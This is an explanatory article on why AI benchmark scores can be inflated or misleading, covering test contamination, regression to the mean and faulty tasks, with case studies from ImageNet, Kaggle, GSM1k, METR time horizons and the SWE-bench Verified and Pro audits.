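T₁ is the model's true score on all the items the original recipe could have produced, and T₂ is its true score on all the items the copied recipe could have produced. The old score exceeds T₁ if someone selected a lucky result, trained the model on the items, or tuned it to them. The gap between T₁ and T₂ is a difference in difficulty. The last part is sampling noise in the new test, which averages zero and shrinks as the test gets longer.

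When one model scores lower on new questions, the cause could be harder questions, inflated old scores, or both, so researchers compare many models. A harder test should lower every model's score but leave the ranking much as it was. If the old scores were inflated, the models that developers had tuned most heavily should fall furthest and drop in the ranking.

Researchers can also plot the new scores against the old ones and fit a line. A slope of 1 means that a model scoring one point higher on the old test scores, on average, one point higher on the new one. If the gains came partly from luck or tuning, the slope should be below 1, as it is in the shrinkage formula. Researchers can also test models that predate the original test. These models can't have trained on it, so any fall in their scores is due only to harder questions. This check works only if the models are good enough at the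 task for a fall to show.

### Ten years of image recognition

Recht and colleagues built new versions of two benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet, in which models name the main object in a photograph, and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, in which models sort very small images into ten categories. They then tested models ranging from methods older than deep learning to the best of 2018.

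Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives a few of the results, with 95% intervals for the new scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Old score | New score | Fall | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% (88.3–91.0) | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
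| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% (71.1–75.1) | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% (66.1–67.9) | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Selecting models for their lucky scores can't explain drops this large. The original ImageNet scores come from 50,000 images, so an 80% score has a standard error of only 0.18 points. Even if 1,000 equally good models were tested, the highest score would overstate that model's accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

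Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder and that heavy tuning to the old ones was an unlikely explanation for the drop in scores, although researchers had been choosing designs by their scores on the old images for years. The ranking of models hardly changed, and the newest models, which had the most opportunity to be tuned, lost fewer points than the older ones. Each additional point on the old images corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19). On ImageNet, the fitted line predicts a new score of 46.4% for a model that scored 60% on the old images and 68.6% for one that scored 80%, so the better model loses about two points less.

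The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test tends to take fewer points from a model near full marks. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate less than doubled. To allow for this, Recht and colleagues also convert each score to the matching position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main results all fell by between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from weakest to strongest, as would happen on a uniformly harder test. Among the eight ImageNet models, the two weakest fell by about 0.32 and the other six by 0.34 to 0.36. The stronger models' extra fall is equivalent to about one percentage point, and a little tuning could be the reason.

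Scores on the new ImageNet test depended heavily on the choice of images. Recht and colleagues had at least ten online workers judge whether each image showed the labelled object. They then built three versions of the test from correctly labelled images on the same website, each with a different level of agreement among the workers. Average scores fell by 11.8 points on the version meant to match the original test and by 3.2 points on one with clearer images, but rose by 2.1 points on the version with the clearest images.

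The matching step was itself flawed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall in scores on the new ImageNet test to regression to the mean in the images' ratings rather than the models' scores. Suppose eight out of ten workers approve a photograph. If it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered out unclear images, it is probably at least that clear. If it comes from an unfiltered pool, its rating is more likely to be high by chance, and another group of workers would probably rate it lower. Matching new photographs to ImageNet ones on their first ratings therefore makes the new test harder than the old one.

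In a simple model from the paper, this bias disappears slowly as more workers rate each image. With one plausible choice of starting distributions, if n workers rate each image, a fraction n/(n + 4) of the new images are as clear as ImageNet's, and the rest are no clearer than those in the unfiltered pool. That fraction is 71% with 10 workers and 91% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each image. In the original ratings, the new images had seemed slightly clearer, with an average approval of 73%, compared with 71% for the old ones. In the new ratings they were less clear, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average fall unexplained. Some of the rest may be due to tuning, or to other differences between the two sets of images.

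### Random splits in Kaggle competitions

Splitting one large test at random is a much easier way to match difficulty than writing a second test. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, routinely splits its tests into a public part and a private part. Competitors submit answers for the whole test, as often as the rules allow, and see their score on the public part each time. They see their score on the private part only when the competition ends. They can tune their models to the public part but not to the private one, so T₁ and T₂ are the same.

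In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy. In most of them, the average public score was within two points of the average private score and about as likely to be lower as higher. Five had larger gaps. One of these had not split its data at random, one had data from only seven people, and the other three had only 90, 100 and 209 items in one part of the test.

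These averages cover every submission, including thousands that nobody would have picked as a winner. Selection should have more effect on the top 10%, which Roelofs and colleagues examined separately. In two of the four largest accuracy competitions, the top submissions had about the same public and private scores. In the other two, the scores differed by about a point, but in one of them the private scores were higher.

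In the competition where scores fell, entrants predicted which insurance options customers would buy. The public part had 59,657 items, the private part had 139,199, and accuracy was around 55%. The standard error of the gap between public and private accuracy is therefore about 0.24 points, so a one-point fall is probably not just due to how the items were split. The fall is small considering that entrants made 24,532 submissions and many of them presumably adjusted their models in response to their public scores.

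Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect a test against this kind of tuning. Most language-model benchmarks are far shorter. The leaders in Xu and colleagues' split-half test lost more than two points on average, even without tuning to one half in particular. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about repeated use of a very large test, but they provide little evidence about a benchmark of 30 or 500 items.

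Kaggle competitions also provide little evidence about contamination. Entrants mostly trained models on data that the organisers supplied, and the organisers withheld the test answers. Language models train on a large share of the public web, which may include both the questions and the answers.

### A fresh copy of a school mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for contamination in GSM8k, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Scale AI paid people to write a new set of similar problems, GSM1k, without help from any language model. They wrote 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed checks for correctness and quality. Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The project cost about $180,000.

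They checked the difficulty of the copy in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test. The average person solved 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people.
- They ran two older models that could not have trained on GSM8k, and found almost no difference.

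The older models tell us little about whether the new problems are as hard as the originals. GPT-2, for example, solved less than 1% of each set, so its score would have been about the same even if the new problems had been much harder. The evidence from people is more useful, and suggests that the new set was about as hard as the original or slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues then ran more than 60 models on both tests. They used two prompts with different worked examples and answer formats.

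| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Fall, first prompt | Fall, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
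| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

GSM8k's test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the fall in score is about 2 points for a model that scores 50% and 1 point for one that scores 93%. Yi-6B-Chat's fall is about four standard errors, while GPT-4o's result is consistent with anything from a rise of 1.8 points to a fall of 2.2. The seven results above 88% on GSM8k fell by an average of 0.2 points. These models answered the same problems, so averaging their results doesn't remove the luck they shared.

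Most sizes and versions of Microsoft's Phi models and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, but Mistral Large was an exception. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve this kind of problem whether or not it has seen the answers. If so, a score that doesn't fall doesn't prove that the developer kept the test out of the training data.

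The largest falls are partly due to luck, so they are also subject to regression to the mean. The second prompt allows a partial check. The ten models that fell most under the first prompt fell by an average of 6.2 points, but by only 3.9 under the second. Eleven models scored higher on the new problems than on the old ones under the first prompt, by an average of 1.3 points, but scored 0.4 points lower on them under the second. Much of this second change comes from one model, DeepSeek-Math, whose GSM8k score rose from 19% to 76% when the prompt changed, probably because it had been presenting its answers in the wrong format. Both prompts used the same problems, so the check covers only luck that depends on the prompt. Even so, the headline figure of 8 points probably overstates how much the worst model's score had been inflated.

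Contamination seems to explain only part of the remaining falls. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8k's problems, which should be more likely if the model has trained on them. Scores tended to fall further for models that were more likely to produce the problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7 points, although the model was not especially likely to produce the problems. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems or chose their final checkpoint by its GSM8k score. Choosing a checkpoint that way selects on a noisy result, so some of the falls may still be regression to the mean.

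### Questions newer than the model

Writing a new version of a test by hand is slow and expensive, but competitions supply new, dated questions for free. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from competition websites and lets readers compare a model's scores on problems published before and after a chosen date. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, before developers can have trained on the problems.

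Competitions vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on the later problems does not show by itself that the earlier ones had leaked. A comparison with another model helps:

excess fall = (fall of the suspected model) − (fall of a model that could not have seen the old problems)

A harder competition lowers both models' scores by roughly the same amount, although the drops can differ if the scores are far apart. Timing also helps distinguish a change in difficulty from contamination. A change in difficulty affects all models from the same date, while contamination should make each model's scores fall starting at its own training cut-off.

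In 2024, LiveCodeBench found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from the website LeetCode that appeared after the models' release in late 2023, while OpenAI's models did about equally well on problems from before and after that date. MathArena reported strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024 but also found that the best models did well on new competitions. These results don't support discounting every model's scores by the same amount.

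The AIME results from Hochlehnert and colleagues allow a similar calculation, with each model compared with its starting model. Between the 2024 and 2025 problems, LIMR's score fell 10.9 points more than its starting model's, and OpenThinker's showed no extra fall.

Annual competitions have too few problems to measure small changes in a model's score. For a model that scores about 85%, the difference between two 30-problem tests has a standard error of about 9 points, so a fall in a single model's score would have to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. GSM1k is long enough to detect a 4-point fall in such a model about 80% of the time. Detecting a 3-point fall would take about 2,200 problems in each test, by the formula used earlier for training runs with p(1 − p) in place of σ². New competitions can therefore reveal severe contamination in one model, or moderate contamination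 shared by many, but not the small falls that selection usually produces.

A recent question also isn't necessarily new. People who write competition problems sometimes reuse ideas, so a model's training data may contain a similar question.

### Estimates that rose on a larger test

New questions can also raise a model's score. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by a time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

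chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, so the total went from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR listed the old and new estimates side by side for seven models:

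| Model | Change | Old estimate in minutes (95% interval) | New estimate in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
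| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

The estimates for the five newer models rose, and those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell. This is the opposite of regression to the mean, which would have brought the highest and lowest estimates closer together. These changes also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 days.

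METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it did not use a fixed rule to choose them. Most of the old tasks remained, so this was not a fully independent second test. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that does not explain the rises for the models it checked most thoroughly. On the old tasks, the new software lowered o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Adding the new tasks then raised both estimates above their original values.

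The large percentage falls for GPT-4 may reflect quite small changes in its performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A slightly lower success rate can therefore halve the estimated horizon in that range, which includes both GPT-4 estimates.

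Later corrections lowered the horizons instead. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its calculation had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also warned of another kind of regression to the mean. The length of many tasks is uncertain because METR bases it on a few people's times or an expert's estimate. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be shorter than they look, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

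By then the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks. Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

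The trend is more dependable than the estimate for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could make an individual horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would affect old and new models alike, so the rate of progress would be nearly unchanged.

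### Is every public test compromised?

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that evaluators should treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By this rule, GSM1k counts as leaked from the moment Zhang and colleagues first sent it to a commercial model. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new tasks from competitions. Nearly all of these researchers work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions.

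The rule makes sense for models trained after that day but can't apply to the model under test, whose training was already complete. GSM1k's first results are therefore sound, regardless of what happened to the problems later. Launch-day scores on old public benchmarks are the least reliable, because developers have had years in which they could have trained on the test.

A leaked test can still be useful for ranking models. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that the order of ImageNet models hardly changed on new images. They say the same about Kaggle entries, although Roelofs and colleagues compared scores there rather than ranks, because tiny differences can reorder closely matched entries. If all the models have had similar exposure to a test, their scores may all be too high while their order is still right.

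Models can change rank on new questions when their exposure to the test data differs. On GSM8k, the small specialised model Math-Shepherd scored 82.6% and the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 81.7%. On the new problems, Math-Shepherd scored 75.4% and Llama 80.6%. The order also reversed with the second prompt. Most of the evidence on rankings comes from image models trained on the same images. It is riskier to compare a specialised model with a general one, or models from developers who handle test data differently.

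METR's tasks provide a more recent comparison, since about 15% of them are public. When METR left these out, most models' time horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done so well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task, which involves improving a program's performance, and that a few tasks can change an estimate substantially. The public and private tasks also differ in content, so the comparison can't separate leakage from a real strength.

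Private benchmarks can also reach a point where the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this among the top five models on 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between the 52 public benchmarks and the eight with private test items. With only eight private benchmarks, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured how close the top scores were, not whether they were inflated, and real progress will eventually bring top scores close together on a private test too.

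Developers can also prepare for a type of question without seeing the actual questions. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has 120 semi-private puzzles, which testers send to commercial models, and 120 fully private ones. Even so, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that current models' reasoning depends on how well their training data covers a subject, and that this has created new forms of contamination. A new test made the same way would not reveal such preparation, because practice on one type of puzzle helps just as much with new puzzles of that type. Evaluators need a different kind of task to find out whether the ability extends further.

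## What does the history of coding benchmarks show?

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI model can repair real software. It soon became a standard figure in launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI told developers to stop reporting it and use SWE-bench Pro instead, but five months later it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It had found many faulty tasks in both benchmarks, and signs that models had seen some of the answers. Leaked answers raise scores and most faulty tests lower them, so the two problems can partly offset each other in a model's score.

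### How a bug report becomes a launch figure

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tasks in the original SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and that the project's programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

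Hidden tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, to check that the model has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a test may reject a different fix that works equally well. Some reports also leave out details that the tests require. To make Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500. Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that almost half of the 500 (231) come from a single project, the web framework Django.

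*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic then reported the score alongside their other headline results, and how the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use. But progress slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

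### The audit of Verified

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, which involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation". That name isn't in the task description, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't include. One mathematics task describes a single problem, but the original programmers had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three.

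The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks are sound, the faulty ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lax, because lax tests let models pass and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 regularly passed.

OpenAI then looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and original fix for each task, and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one Django task from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a description and fix from the task's ID number alone.

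This shows that the models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, but does not say how much more likely. It also has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without the faulty tasks.

### How the two faults interact

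A leaked answer helps most on a task with an unfair test, because memory can supply the detail that the description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen in the previous six months.

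Suppose a model can properly fix 90% of the reported problems and was not trained on any of the answers. If it fails all 82 faulty tasks, it will solve about 376 of the other 418 and score 75%. If it had instead memorized enough answers to pass half of the faulty tasks, it would score 83%. The second score is closer to the model's real ability of 90%, but only because the points gained from memorization offset some of the points lost to faulty tasks.

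Later scores went well above the apparent limit. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, as reported by the model's developer. A model with that score fails 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorized the answers or guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

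None of this is regression to the mean, and an independent rerun would reproduce it.

### A harder replacement

Scale AI had already built a successor to deal with both leaked answers and easy tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases in three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps it private so that it can later check whether models have become too well adapted to the public set.
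- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from startups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code.

The open-source projects in SWE-Bench Pro have licences that put conditions on reuse, which Deng and colleagues hoped would discourage companies from training on them. The code may still have ended up in training data.

In the first results, leading models that scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public set of SWE-bench Pro. Most of this drop is probably because Pro's tasks are harder, since Deng and colleagues left out small fixes. The average solution in Pro changes 107 lines of code across four files, while 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

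The limits on each attempt also affected scores. In the early runs, a model could use at most 50 turns and $2 per task. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 25.9% under these limits and 41.8% when Scale AI allowed 250 turns and unlimited spending. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 17.6% to 42.7%. After the first run with the looser limits, Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* page listed GPT-5 at 36.3%, below its later score of 41.8%, and warned that the results might change.

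The order of the models is another reason to think that Pro is simply harder. Morph lists eight models with developers' scores on both tests. All eight scored 15 to 26 points lower on Pro, and the four best on Verified came in the same order on Pro. The other four were within half a point of one another on Verified. But the order doesn't rule out contamination that helped every model about equally.

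### Public and private code

The commercial set tests models on code they are unlikely to have seen. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that at release Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public set to 17.8% on the commercial set, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's leaderboard for the commercial set gives newer pairs of scores. The table shows the release pairs and the four newer pairs for which Scale used the same harness on both sets. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the intervals for the falls assume that the two scores are independent.

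| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% ± 3.0 | 17.8% ± 4.5 | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% ± 3.1 | 14.9% ± 4.2 | 8.2 ± 5.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high effort) | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

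Every model scored lower on private code, and the four newer models' scores fell by an average of 10 points. The drops for the two Claude models could be due to chance. The real intervals are wider than these because tasks from the same codebase tend to be similarly difficult.

Part of the fall may come from a difference in difficulty rather than from contamination or overfitting. The two sets come from different software, and Scale did not try to match their difficulty. Codebases vary widely in this respect. On some of the public projects, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. A startup's code may also follow habits that are rare in open-source projects, which would make it harder even for a model that had seen neither set.

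The changes in ranking are a little more informative, since a harder test alone should leave the order mostly unchanged. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7 points on public code but trails it by 4 on private code. GPT-5.4 might have had more exposure to the public projects, or it might be weaker at the kinds of work the startups do. This pair is also the most extreme of the six possible comparisons among the newer models, so some of the reversal is probably luck.

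The held-out set would make a better comparison, because Scale designed it to resemble the public one. For a model that scores about 60%, the difference between its scores on the two sets would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a fall of 5 points would stand out. Scale has not published any scores on the held-out set.

Reports of larger falls compare scores obtained under different limits. Morph's table lists Sonnet 4 at 9.1% on commercial code and 42.7% on public code, an apparent fall of 34 points. The 9.1% comes from the original release, but the 42.7% comes from the later run with looser limits. Under the original limits, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public set, so the fall was 8.5 points. The same mistake makes GPT-5's fall look like 27 points instead of 8.

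### The audit of Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI checked all 731 tasks in Pro's public set, after the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. GPT-5 could have achieved nearly a third of that rise from the start with higher effort and looser limits. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task.

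The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions left out requirements, and a few descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. These faults lower scores. Other tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

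A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 105 of them. Lax tests could explain about 69 of those passes. In the other 36 or more, the model met a requirement that the engineers thought it could not reasonably have known. Broken tasks therefore do not lower every model's score by the same amount, and developers' launch notes suggest that memorisation is one reason. OpenAI warned in its April 2026 table for GPT-5.5 of evidence that models had memorised Pro tasks, and Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some problems in both Verified and Pro. Ganhotra points out that both companies kept reporting the scores.

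In September 2026, Scale released a second version of Pro with 642 tasks it had validated. Scale Labs' leaderboard for this version lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4%, Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1%.

This suggests that faulty tasks had been lowering the best models' scores on the old version. A model that solved all 642 tasks and none of the 89 that Scale dropped would have scored 87.8% on the original 731, close to the highest score Morph lists for that version, 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the two versions are not directly comparable, because the models on the new leaderboard are more recent and the tasks had been public for a year. If Scale used models' failures to decide which tasks to examine, as OpenAI did, the validation would also have removed hard tasks more often than easy ones.

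New private tests are still difficult. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private code. Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% on them. The model attempted each task eight times, but with only ten tasks the standard error could still be as high as 15 points. The 60-point gap between this score and the one on Pro's second version is too large to be luck, and most of it probably comes from harder tasks and stricter grading.

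### Developers' scores and standard reruns

In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran current models on Verified with the same simple harness and instructions. SWE-bench says it makes general fixes to this harness but does not tune it for higher scores. Willison gives the results for the top ten models. Developers' own scores for eight of these appear in Morph's list and on There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

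| Model | Developer's score | SWE-bench team's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8% | 72.8% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.8% | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 71.4% | 5.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 3.3 |

All eight developers' scores are higher, by an average of 4.9 points. Choosing the best of several runs cannot explain a gap that large. A score of 77% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 points. Even if none of that error came from the choice of tasks, which all the runs share, the best of 50 runs would be only about 4.2 points too high. Xu and colleagues' correction for luck at the top of the Verified leaderboard was only 0.9 points. Differences between harnesses are a more likely cause, since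 switching harnesses has changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points. Some developers may also have used a higher reasoning effort, which could be why GPT-5.2 has the largest gap.

Scores on Verified do not always cover the same tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch itself leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its computers. GPT-5's published 74.9% would be between 71.4% and 76.0% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23.

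On SWE-Bench Pro, outside testers' scores differ from one another as much as they differ from the developers' scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports runs of several models with Terminus-2, a harness that gives a model only a command line. The table compares the results of these runs with Scale's scores and with developers' figures taken from CAIS, Morph and AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results.

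| Model | Developer's score | Scale Labs | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra high effort) | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% |
| Muse Spark | 52.4% | 55.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 46.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4% | 41.0% | – |

The harness differs in every case, so neither Scale's nor CAIS's results can safely show whether a developer misstated its model's score. Scale's results alone would suggest that Anthropic overstated Opus 4.5 by 6 points and OpenAI slightly understated GPT-5.4, while CAIS's would suggest that Anthropic's figure was accurate and OpenAI's was 7 points too high.

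CAIS also ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, which is much closer to a true independent rerun. The full model scored 54.7% against OpenAI's 57.7%, mini 50.7% against 54.4%, and nano 52.1% against 52.4%. OpenAI's scores averaged 2.3 points higher, so matching the harness removed most of the gap, especially for the smaller models, which had been 15 and 16 points lower in Terminus-2. The remaining difference could include a little selected luck, and could also come from CAIS's precautions against cheating, which OpenAI may not have used.

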